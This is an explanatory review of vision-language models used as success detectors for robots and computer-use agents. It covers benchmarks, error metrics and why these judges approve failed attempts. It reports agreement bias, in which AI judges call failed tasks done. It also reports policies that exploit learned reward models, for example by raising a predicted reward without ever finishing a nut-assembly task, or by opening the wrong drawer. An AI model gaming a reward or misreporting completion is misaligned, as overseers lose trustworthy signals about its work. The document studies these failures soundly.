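# False completion judgements by vision-language models, and whether focused questions correct them

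## Asking a vision-language model whether a task is done

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Robotics researchers and developers of programs that operate a computer for a user use these models as success detectors. They give the model the instruction and some pictures of the attempt, and ask whether the task was completed. The model sometimes answers yes when the task has failed. Researchers have measured how often this happens, looked for the causes, and tried asking again with narrower questions about the objects in the scene.

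*RoboReward* (2026) reports a case in which a robot arm was told to "Pull the drawer out". The gripper missed the handle and fell over to the right, and the drawer stayed closed. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, gave the attempt five out of five, which means that every requirement was satisfied. When asked to describe the video, the model got the static scene right, including the label on a can of green beans. But it wrongly described the gripper's fingers closing around the handle and the arm "dragging the wooden box with it by the handle".

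### What people do with the verdict

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) list four uses for a vision-language model's verdict on whether a task is done: as a reward in training, a filter on training data, a score for comparing robots' control programs, and a signal to retry.

A wrong yes does the most damage when it is used as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a control program, or policy, becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned reward, so it learns to repeat failures that were rewarded. *RoboReward* trained one policy on a real arm with different sources of reward and ran 20 trials after each training run. When the task was to move a toy monkey onto a towel, the policy started at 5% success. Training with rewards from a human raised this to 75%, while rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 raised it only to 10%, or from one success to two. The experiment does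 not isolate the effect of wrong yeses, because the same model also scored a success too low, giving two out of five to an attempt that did open a drawer. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a starker case, a nut-assembly task in which the reward predicted by the model rose throughout training but the policy never completed the task. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), this is the main way in which general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail as sources of reward.

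A rising success rate can also hide the damage. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with reward from a learned visual model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

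When verdicts are used to filter training data, a wrong yes adds a failed attempt to the examples that the next policy learns to imitate. *VLAW* (2026) found direct yes-or-no verdicts too optimistic for this purpose and accepted an attempt only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives, though a stricter threshold can also reject real successes. When verdicts are used to score policies, wrong yeses inflate the success rate, and they can reverse a ranking if one policy's failures look more like successes than another's. When the verdict determines whether the robot retries, a wrong yes sends it on to a step that assumes the last one worked, while a wrong no causes an unnecessary retry.

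These uses do not all need the same accuracy. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that the harder a policy optimises against a verdict, the more accurate the verdict must be. Choosing the best of several attempts requires only ranking them correctly, which their strongest detectors do fairly well. The 27 detectors they tested included recent general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but none was good enough for step-by-step reward or live monitoring.

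### The question-and-answer format

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early form of the question, treating success detection as visual question answering (VQA) in a format called SuccessVQA. The researchers began with recordings of attempts, including agents following instructions in a simulated playroom and a robot arm inserting and removing gears. Human raters marked whether each attempt succeeded and, if so, at which frame. Where raters disagreed, the majority decided, and the median of their first success frames became the point of success. Every later frame also counted as success unless the attempt undid the task, as when the arm pulled a gear back out.

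The team then cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and kept eight frames from each clip. They paired every clip with a question from a template, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and an answer. The answer was yes if the clip ended in success frames and no otherwise. They used this data to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a DeepMind vision-language model. They adjusted the layers that process images and left the language layers unchanged.

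The model's answers apply to single clips, so Du and colleagues combined them to judge each attempt. For the gears, where success depends on the state of the basket, they counted an attempt as successful if the model answered no for the first clip and yes for the last. In the playroom, where the behaviour itself can be the task, a yes on any clip was enough. This second rule makes it easier for failed attempts to pass. If a detector wrongly answered yes on 5% of clips and its errors were independent, it would pass 40% of failed attempts that run to ten clips.

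### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no verdict on an attempt has four possible outcomes.

| | Detector answers "done" | Detector answers "not done" |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt succeeded** | correct acceptance | missed success (false negative) |
| **Attempt failed** | false completion judgement (false positive) | correct rejection |

Failure recall is the share of failed attempts that the detector calls failed, and success recall is the share of successful attempts that it calls successful. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so guessing scores 0.50. The false-positive rate, which some papers report, is one minus failure recall.

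Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when most attempts fail. Suppose a policy tries a task 100 times and fails 90 times. A detector with a failure recall of 0.80 and a success recall of 0.90 rejects 72 of the failures and accepts 9 of the 10 successes, for a plain accuracy of 0.81. A program that always answers "not done" scores 0.90. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the detector higher, at 0.85 to the program's 0.50. Navasardyan and colleagues traced one specialised detector's published accuracy of about 0.81 to a test set with 80% failures, and measured the detector's balanced accuracy at 0.53.

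Balanced accuracy can also hide errors. The useful detector in the example answered "done" for 27 attempts, 18 of which had failed. Scoring the policy with these answers would give a success rate of 27% when the true rate is 10%, and using them to filter training data would produce a set that is two-thirds failures. A detector that accepts every success and half the failures also has the same balanced accuracy, 0.75, as one that rejects every failure and half the successes. Failure recall is the more relevant metric for false completion judgements because it measures the share of failures that the detector rejects.

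Even failure recall averages over easy and hard failures. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failed attempts had made little progress and were easy to score low.

### Early results on familiar and unfamiliar scenes

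Flamingo is several generations old, so Du and colleagues' results are now mostly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later work. Without fine-tuning, the model performed at chance in the playroom. After training on more than half a million recordings, its balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new recordings of familiar kinds, 85.0% when new agents performed known tasks, and 59.3% on tasks absent from the training data. A detector built specially for the playroom scored 80.6%, 85.4% and 49.9% on the same three tests.

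Changing the view lowered the fine-tuned model's score less than changing the task did. Switching from the front camera to the back one lowered its score on the gear tasks by 5 to 8 points, compared with 11 to 48 points for the specially built detectors. Unfamiliar objects in the basket lowered it by at most 4.5 points. On videos of people doing everyday chores, the model scored 99% on the training clips but only 62% on clips from new videos, which looks like memorisation.

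Moderate differences in accuracy may not matter much when a detector is used to filter demonstrations. Du and colleagues trained policies for inserting the large gear only on demonstrations that a detector had accepted. The specially built detector was 99% accurate on that task and Flamingo was 95% accurate, and the resulting policies succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 trials, respectively.

*Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024), a short study from the University of Pennsylvania, used the same format with far less data. Luo fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an open model, on single images. With 25 recordings of a robot sweeping a cloth across a table, the model reached 95% accuracy on new images of that task. With 400 recordings of varied household tasks, it reached 70.3% on tasks that were not in its training data, and wrongly answered yes for a third of the images where the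 correct answer was no. Rewording the question barely changed the cloth detector's accuracy (94%), but rotating, blurring or otherwise altering the images reduced it to 75%. Every error on the altered images was a missed success.

Luo took the last three images of each demonstration as successes and earlier images from the same demonstration as failures. This is a weakness in the study, because a half-finished success is much easier to reject than an attempt that went wrong at the end and left the scene looking nearly right.

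### One image, two images, a video

One clear image can show a state, such as a drawer being open. It can't show that the robot opened the drawer, which may have been open from the start. Images from before and after the attempt show the change, but not who made it, how, or in what order the steps happened. Checking whether a robot pressed a button twice, or wiped the table and then returned the cloth to its hook, therefore requires a video.

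According to Liang and colleagues, a single frame can show whether a scene is compatible with the goal, a before-and-after pair shows the direction of change, and a complete recording can show the outcome. Working systems use all three kinds of evidence. The lighter version of the evaluator in *PROVE* (2026) gives the model only images from the end of the attempt, with the instruction "Do not infer unobserved history". *InSight* (2026) compares an image from before the attempt with one from after it, keeps the accepted trials as training demonstrations and discards the others.

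A video provides more evidence only if the sampled frames include the decisive moment. At one frame per second, a slipped grasp can happen between two frames, and *SOLE-R1* lists missed brief events among the recurrent errors of every model it examined. A long recording may also be the worse choice when the question is only about the final state, because most of its frames show the robot approaching the goal and few show whether it reached it.

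### Where a wrong "yes" comes from

A hallucinated success is a false completion judgement backed by a stated observation that the image does not support. The term follows the wider literature. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in these models as text inconsistent with the visual input or with established knowledge. It separates errors about which objects are present, about an object's attributes, and about relations and events in the scene. The drawer description is an error about events, because the objects were right but the grasp was invented. A bare yes is not a hallucinated success, because it states no observation to check. When the description comes from a separate request, as it did for the drawer, it is evidence of a misreading but does not prove that the misreading produced the score.

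Sometimes the image lacks the evidence needed to judge the task. The robot's arm may block the camera, or the contact between two parts may be on the far side. Liang and colleagues labelled a collection of real-robot videos and found that over a third of single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. None of the detectors they tested had a way to report this lack of evidence, and most of the detectors that compared two images reported progress even when the view showed nothing of the task. Rewording the question can't recover what the camera missed, so the model needs either another view or permission to abstain. *PROVE* has a prompt that treats insufficient evidence as a failure and sets a separate flag, which prevents false completions but lowers success recall somewhat. *WorldFailBench* (2026) allows "unjudgeable" as a third answer.

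The same recording can count as a success or a failure if the success criterion is unclear. *WorldFailBench* counts a task as done once the completed state has appeared, even if the state changes afterwards. *RoboReward* judges only the final state. A cup that the robot sets on a shelf and then knocks off passes under the first rule but fails under the second. Such cases are common enough to matter. Liang and colleagues scored their recordings both by the actions completed and by the conditions still holding, and the two final scores differed in over a third of the executions.

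The label can also be wrong, in which case the model's yes may have been right. Human agreement in Du's playroom corresponded to a balanced accuracy of about 88%, so a detector at 85% had little room to improve. Benchmark builders now check for wrong labels. *RoboReward* had a person review every test example and dropped those whose label the video did not justify. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their examples by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous with another from the same source.

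The toy monkey from the training experiment shows that these categories can be hard to separate. In the last frame of one recording, the gripper is still holding the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 again gave five out of five and described the robot placing the toy on the cloth. *RoboReward* calls the monkey "obviously hovering" in one passage and the frame "ambiguous" in another. If the monkey is obviously hovering, the model hallucinated a success. If the frame is ambiguous, the model assumed the robot had finished when the image didn't show whether it had.

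### Asking again

Re-questioning means asking the model one or more further questions about the same attempt before accepting its verdict. The follow-up is often a state question, such as "Is the gripper still holding the monkey?" A state question is about a single object state, which is a checkable fact such as where an object is or whether it is open, held or upright.

Self-asking is a form of re-questioning in which the model writes and answers its own follow-up questions. People don't have to decide in advance which objects matter for each task, but the model that decides instead may already have misread the scene.

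## Benchmarks: how often failed attempts are judged successful

Developers usually test a success detector on recordings from their own collection, which tend to share a robot, a camera position and a way of producing failures. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to test how well detectors work on recordings from other collections. They screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, 12 of real robots and 2 of simulated ones. The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 successful. Each attempt comes with the instruction, a visual record and a single label.

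FailBench uses the labels that came with each collection, so the definition of success varies between collections. In RH20T, a large collection of attempts by robot arms under human remote control, the operator rated each attempt from 0 to 9. FailBench counts 0 (the robot malfunctioned) and 1 (the robot finished but missed the goal) as failures. In the two simulated collections, the simulator checked whether the goal condition held. BotFails marks mistakes frame by frame, and FailBench counts an attempt as failed if any frame is marked, even though the robot could have recovered from its mistake. Several collections had a middle grade such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress", and FailBench leaves those attempts out. This makes the labels cleaner but removes near-misses, which are probably the hardest attempts to judge.

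About three quarters of the failures arose naturally while a policy or a person controlled the robot. In other cases, a person made the mistake on purpose, the robot followed a script that led to failure, or researchers constructed the failure afterwards, for example by editing a successful trajectory. Natural failures seem slightly harder to detect. Balanced accuracy, averaged over all the detectors tested, is about 0.60 on the eight collections of natural failures and 0.65 on the four collections that pair successes with planned or constructed failures, though the two groups overlap.

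### FailBench scores

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors: six general-purpose vision-language models, two models trained for robotics but not for failure detection, and five models fine-tuned to detect failures. They ran each one with its developers' recommended prompt and settings where these existed. Models that accept video received the clip, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames from it.

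The mean in the table gives equal weight to the 13 collections that contain both successes and failures. REFLECT, the remaining collection, contains only failures, so it has a failure recall but no balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on contact-rich assembly | Failure recall on REFLECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
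| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Guardian | fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| RoboReward-8B | fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| ViFailback-8B | fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
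| Qwen3-VL-2B | general | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| RoboFAC-7B | fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, gets roughly one verdict in four wrong. Its lead over Gemma-4-31B is too small to matter, and Gemma scores higher (0.76 to 0.74) when all attempts are pooled.

The lowest scores come from REASSEMBLE, in which people steered an arm through assembly and disassembly steps on a board of small parts. No detector scored above 0.60 there, although Gemma reached 0.61 in a later run. Combining models doesn't help much. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78 overall, against 0.76 for the best one alone. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55.

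Assembly is hard for detectors to judge even with plenty of footage. REASSEMBLE attempts come with three camera views, including one from the robot's wrist, yet the detectors average 0.52. They average 0.66 on UR5-Fail, where they see only images from the start and end of each attempt, and 0.72 on RoboFAC, which has a single camera. The kind of visual evidence seems to matter more than the amount. Whether a peg is fully seated may be visible only in a few dozen pixels, while a block on the wrong plate is easy to see. Navasardyan and colleagues found this pattern when they reviewed the errors by hand. Detectors mostly caught a robot acting on the wrong object and mostly missed slipped grasps and grippers that closed on nothing. The team did not label the whole benchmark by type of failure, so they couldn't measure the difference.

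### Which way the errors lean

Only REFLECT directly shows how often each detector accepts failures, and it has just 30 scripted kitchen episodes. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of them as successes in the main test, for a failure recall of 0.40. When the team reran the model as a baseline for an image-cropping experiment, it accepted 13, for a recall of 0.57. They don't explain the change, which is not large at five verdicts, but the second run used the most deterministic settings available, which may have contributed. Both runs suggest that the model accepts roughly half of these failures.

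Gemini 3 Flash's error rates on the whole benchmark can be roughly estimated by comparing its errors with those of RoboFAC-7B. RoboFAC-7B labels almost every attempt a failure, so nearly all its errors are rejected successes. A detector that shares few errors with it must therefore err mainly by accepting failures. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap in errors between every pair of detectors by dividing the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The result for Gemini 3 Flash and RoboFAC-7B is 0.11. Together with the two models' pooled balanced accuracies, this implies that Gemini accepted about 36% of the failed attempts and rejected about 16% of the successful ones.

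By the same calculation, Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest general-purpose model, accepted nearly every attempt, including about 86% of failures. Gemma-4-31B accepted only about 15% of failures but rejected about a third of successes. These figures assume that RoboFAC-7B rejected nearly every success and accepted almost no failures across the benchmark, as it did on the one collection for which the team published its counts.

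If the estimate for Gemma is right, it complicates Navasardyan and colleagues' conclusion that there is a systematic tendency to judge attempts successful when the evidence is ambiguous. They base this mostly on an informal reading of Gemma's written reasoning. Gemma may well have this tendency on ambiguous recordings, but most of its errors on the benchmark seem to be successful attempts judged as failures.

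### Why fine-tuning for failure didn't help

All five models fine-tuned to detect failure scored below the general-purpose models they started from. The gaps were negligible for Guardian (0.627 against 0.629 for its base model) and FailSense (0.503 against 0.506). They were larger for RoboFAC-7B (0.514 against 0.555), RoboReward-8B (0.619 against 0.675) and ViFailback-8B (0.587 against 0.675). Both models in each pair ran with the same prompt, settings and inputs, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

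Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy on the two of the 14 collections that come from Guardian's own developers, from 0.56 to 0.85 on one and from 0.58 to 0.74 on the other. On the remaining 11 two-class collections, Guardian scored 0.596, below its base model's 0.639. The model had apparently learned what failures look like in its developers' collections and lost some of its general ability.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) shows the same pattern in a newer detector, a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 52,600 recorded attempts. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on new recordings of the SO-101 arm, a robot type in the training data, but lowered it from 79.4% to 78.2% on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. Chen's training method penalised the model for drifting from its original answers on some of the data. A version trained without the penalty did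 worse on the unfamiliar recordings. This fits the idea that fine-tuning overwrites useful general ability, but Chen trained each version only once.

Unbalanced test sets helped to hide the problem, most clearly for RoboFAC-7B. On FailBench's balanced sample from RoboFAC-7B's own collection, it called all 30 failures failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. The published test set has 960 failures and 244 successes. A detector with these recalls would score 0.811 on it, almost exactly the 0.806 that RoboFAC reported, and always answering "failure" would score 0.797. ViFailback's test set is even less balanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Always answering "failure" scores 0.89 there, 0.01 below the published score for ViFailback's base model.

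Training on data like this could also teach a model to answer "failure" by default, because that answer is usually right. Navasardyan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They overstate when they describe ViFailback-8B as a second detector that answers "failure" almost regardless of the input. It judged a third of the REFLECT failures successful and scored 0.83 on the RoboFAC collection, which a detector that ignored its input could not do.

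The tendency to answer "yes" is common but not universal, and it can reverse within a single model. RoboReward-8B accepted all 30 REFLECT failures, but over the whole benchmark most of its errors were rejected successes, as its heavy error overlap with RoboFAC-7B (0.54) implies. A detector's errors on one collection are therefore a poor guide to the errors it will make on another.

### Agreement bias in judges of software agents

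Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error directly for programs that operate a computer. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, they studied what they call agreement bias, the tendency of a model acting as judge to approve the behaviour it sees. They collected about 1,300 attempts by two agents. One completed 47% of its tasks on VisualWebArena, which simulates shopping, classified-ad and forum websites. The other completed 22% of its tasks on OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop applications.

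The judge received the instruction and the whole sequence of screenshots and actions, then chose between success, partial success and failure. Partial success counted as failure. Scripts with access to the state of the website or computer supplied the correct answers. After the team repaired faults in the web scripts, their results matched human labels almost perfectly on a separate set of attempts.

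The team tested 12 models as judges, two of them with and without extended thinking. The judges approved between 22% and 66% of failed attempts but rejected only 4% to 20% of successful ones. GPT-5 did best on failures, approving 22% of them and rejecting 14% of successes. The lightweight version of Gemini 2.5 did worst. The judges didn't see the agents' own commentary, so it can't explain the approvals. The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, and it persisted across 28 wordings of the scoring scale. It was worse for weaker judges and for attempts by stronger agents, presumably because a stronger agent's failures look more competent.

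In one example, the judge called an attempt successful when the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind but never checked out. The agent typed the product's name into the search box, clicked on the first result and put it in the cart, without sorting or filtering the results.

Andrade and colleagues also tested whether the judge does better with more computation per verdict. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

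| How the judge reached its verdict | Failed web attempts approved | Failed desktop attempts approved |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 56% | 40% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 53% | 37% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, success or failure only | 64% | 39% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of eight verdicts | 52% | 38% |
| Extended thinking | 45% | 27% |
| Extended thinking, majority of eight verdicts | 45% | 29% |

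Written reasoning barely helped, and voting didn't help at all. Voting favours the model's most frequent answer, and on failed web attempts a single sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time, so more samples couldn't help much. Extended thinking cut false approvals by 8 to 10 percentage points compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The paper's claim that more computation doesn't reduce the bias is therefore too strong, although a false approval rate of 45% is still very high.

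The choice of labels also mattered. Removing the "partial success" label raised false approvals on web tasks from 53% to 64%, presumably because the judge now called some of those partial successes full ones. So a plain yes-or-no question may be one of the worse ways to ask about completion, at least on web tasks.

There is much less evidence on robots. Andrade and colleagues used a simulated task in which an arm inserts a hook into a base and then hangs a tool on it. The judge checked the scene every 20 time steps and could make the policy replan its movements. With the judge, the share of runs that completed at least one of the two steps rose from 68% to 78%, but the share that completed both fell from 24% to 16%. With 50 runs, that drop is from 12 successes to 8 and could easily be chance. The team attributes it to failures that the judge missed, but they don't report how often it judged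 a failed state successful.

The practical effect of these misjudgements is clearer for the web agent. The judge reviewed each attempt that the agent considered finished and sent it back with feedback if the task looked incomplete. This raised the agent's success rate only from 45% to 46%. A two-step version of the judge did better, which suggests that the agent could use good feedback.

### High scores from a single screenshot

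Other studies of computer-screen judges sound more encouraging. For *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in Mac applications and had three agents attempt them. Five models then judged each attempt from the instruction and the final screenshot. Their accuracy against human labels ranged from 52% to 73%, which the researchers call "consistently high". An accuracy of 73% is respectable for a judge that sees one image, but 52% is close to guessing if successes and failures were about equally common.

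In a follow-up, *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave the same five models final screenshots from three established benchmarks. Accuracy was 82% to 91% on macOSWorld, 66% to 75% on Windows Agent Arena and 68% to 79% on OSWorld.

Differences in how much the judge can see, what the tasks are, and how many of the attempts succeeded could explain why these scores look so much better than the false-approval rates in the previous section.

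Sumyk and Kosovan attribute the lower scores on Windows and OSWorld to a lack of visible evidence, since a single screenshot can't show a hidden setting or a change in the background. This can't explain the gap between their two Mac results, because the judges saw one final screenshot in both studies, yet GPT-4o scored 61% to 69% in the first and 91% in the second. Seeing more screenshots doesn't guarantee a better score either. On OSWorld, Andrade and colleagues' judge saw the full sequence and was right 71% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, which is within the range that Sumyk and Kosovan's judges achieved with one image. This comparison is loose because the agents and judges differed.

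Task type probably affects how often failed attempts are judged successful. Andrade's judge received the same kind of evidence for web and desktop tasks, but approved 53% of failed web attempts and 37% of failed desktop attempts. Many web tasks depend on comparing options, and a cart with the wrong phone case looks much like a cart with the right one, whereas switching a Mac to dark mode changes the whole screen. The web and desktop attempts also came from different agents, so task type may not explain the whole gap.

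Class balance alone could produce a gap of this size. A judge that accepts 95% of successes and 45% of failures would be 64% accurate if 22% of attempts succeed, as on Andrade's OSWorld runs. If 90% succeed, the same judge would be 91% accurate, though no better at spotting failures. On those OSWorld runs, a program that always answered "failure" would have been 78% accurate, compared with 71% for the step-by-step judge.

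Sumyk and Kosovan's first paper charts how often each agent succeeded, but the follow-up doesn't report how many attempts succeeded on any of its three benchmarks. Neither paper reports accuracy separately for successful and failed attempts. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score on macOSWorld is somewhat suspicious, because this small, old model scored 82% there but only 52% to 61% in the first study. Either the macOSWorld outcomes were very easy to see or the same answer was right most of the time. It's impossible to tell which without knowing how many macOSWorld attempts succeeded, so the high scores there don't contradict the finding that judges approve many failures.

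### Scores for newer models

Newer models are better than those tested in these benchmarks. Chen tested several 2026 models on robot recordings, giving each model four frames from one camera. On 268 attempts by SO-101 arms, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. On 80 of these attempts, covering two tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 96.3%.

These recordings come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's 14 collections. In FailBench's test on that collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71, GPT-4o 0.69 and Gemma-4-31B 0.78, even though they were given three camera views. The choice of attempts may explain part of the gap. FailBench used only the most successful policy's attempts and dropped those that the operator had graded suboptimal. Chen's sample covers seven policies, and a weak policy's failures may be more obvious. Still, a gain of 15 points or more with fewer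 views is good evidence that the models have improved.

They do less well on more varied recordings. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, GPT-6 Astra scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 86% of the time, compared with 89% for Chen's own detector. That detector's balanced accuracy on the same recordings was 78.2%, close to the best model's result on FailBench.

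Chen also collected 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had posted online, then set aside 65 whose outcome was unclear to the person labelling them. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 94.1% of the remaining 135 correctly, and GPT-6 Astra 92.6%. A detector in use would have to give an answer for the unclear videos too, and an unjustified yes seems most likely on those.

Google DeepMind promotes success detection as a main feature of its Gemini Robotics-ER models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on version 1.5, describes two kinds of test. In one, the model has unlimited time to judge a recording. In the other, it must keep up with a moving robot, and a late verdict counts against it if the scene has changed. The report shows the results of these tests only in a chart, but it gives some figures from actual use. On eight long tasks, the system had a 22% failure rate. Success-detection failures,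 in which the system ended a step too early or too late, accounted for 4 percentage points of that rate, and planning errors accounted for 9.

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that version 1.6 improved on 1.5. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) announced that ER 2 could judge raw video and catch spills and slips partway through a task. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces the numbers from Google's chart.

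| Model | Success detection from images | Success detection from video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 82.9% | 76.0% |

On Google's own tests, its best robotics model is wrong about one image in eight and one video in six. Every model does worse on video, but the two tests may use different attempts, so the scores don't show that video makes a given attempt harder to judge. Graesser and Xu warn of the same problem when comparing Google's single-camera and multi-camera scores. Google also doesn't say in its announcements how many of the errors were false completions.

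### What one label per attempt leaves out

Most of these robot scores measure how well a model judges a video or a series of frames. Of FailBench's 14 collections, 12 are video and two provide a start and an end image, so none tests a judge that sees only the final image. Such a judge may do considerably worse. When Chen gave the fine-tuned detector only the final frame of each unfamiliar recording, it ranked a success above a failure 78% of the time, down from 89% with ten frames and extra camera views.

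A single label also can't show why a verdict was wrong. In one REFLECT episode, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma says the apple is visible in the bowl. In a UR5-Fail episode, grapes lying on the table appear from one camera to be in the gripper, and Gemma says they are inside it. FailBench scores both verdicts as errors, although the first describes something that no frame shows and the second rests on a misleading view that two other cameras contradict. Another error might come from a vague instruction, and a follow-up question about an object's position would not correct it.

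FailBench is also limited to arms with simple two-fingered grippers working at a table, so its scores don't measure how well models judge humanoids, mobile robots or robots with human-like hands. The benchmark includes no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Those two models' high scores on SO-101 recordings and hobbyist videos don't show whether they can tell a fully inserted peg from one that stops just short.

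## Experiments on why a model reports success it cannot see

A model may report that a half-inserted peg is "inserted" because it cannot see the gap, or because it infers that a robot that brought the peg to the hole also pushed it in. A benchmark scores both errors the same way, but a sharper picture would fix only the first. HallusionBench, a 2024 test set by Guan and colleagues, made an early version of this distinction by separating "language hallucination", in which a model answers from what it has learned about the world, from "visual illusion", in which it misreads the picture.

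Later studies suggest five reasons why a model may wrongly report success. The model's expectations may override what the image shows. The decisive detail may be too small or hidden. The model may fail to reconcile conflicting camera views. The wording of the question may encourage a yes. Or the model may report success by default unless there is evidence of failure. Several of these causes can act at once, so isolating one requires changing it while holding everything else fixed, which few experiments do.

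### Expectation against the image

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an essential part of a familiar object from each of 118 hand-picked pictures and asked ten models whether the part was visible. One picture shows a plane without its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The team removed most of the parts with an AI image editor and the rest with an eraser tool, and checked that each edit looked natural. The models had to write out their reasoning, then choose one of three answers: the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

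The team also tested whether outside evidence would correct the models. They supplied a simulated result from an object detector, a program that searches a picture for a named object. The result was always negative, correctly indicating that the detector had not found the part. In some runs the model received the result before answering, and in others it received it after a first answer and then answered again.

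All figures in the table are percentages of pictures. The last three columns show how often the model correctly answered "not visible".

| Model | Original picture: "visible" | Edited picture: "clearly visible" | Edited picture: correct | Correct, detector result first | Correct, detector result after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 22.9 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
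| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 27.1 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 24.6 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 32.2 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1 | 46.6 | 52.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9 | 26.3 | 49.2 | 61.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1 | 29.7 | 48.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 51.7 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 56.8 |
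| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 16.1 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 |

The models almost always answered "visible" when the part was there, but on average they detected its removal only 56% of the time. Their answers did depend on the pictures, because a model that always answered "visible" would have detected no removals. Their balanced accuracies ranged from 0.71 to 0.85.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the fewest removals, but it gave the fewest "clearly visible" answers. Most of its errors were "visible but hard to see". The test has no "can't tell" option, and two of the three options mean that the part is there, so a model that is unsure can easily give an answer that counts as a hallucination.

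Each edited picture matches its original except for the missing part, so nothing in the picture supports answering yes. The errors therefore probably come from expectation, but the design doesn't fully isolate that cause. A cleaner test would also remove something optional of the same size, such as a logo on the plane's tail, and compare the error rates. Guo and colleagues instead ran two of the models on RH-Bench, an older hallucination test that they consider less surprising to a model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% and Qwen 3.5 Flash 76%, well above their results on missing parts, but the two tests differ in many other ways.

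Limited vision probably contributes too. Two object detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, got at most 66% and 61% of the pictures right, so many of these parts are hard to find. When these models can't make out a part, they seem to answer as if it is where it belongs.

A robot's instruction may create a similar expectation. Navasardyan and colleagues looked for the causes of errors by reading the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest model in their benchmark whose reasoning they could inspect. In the part of its reasoning meant to verify the outcome, Gemma claimed that the dropped apple was in the bowl, although every frame after the drop shows the bowl empty. The team warns that this inspection followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and supports no statistical claim.

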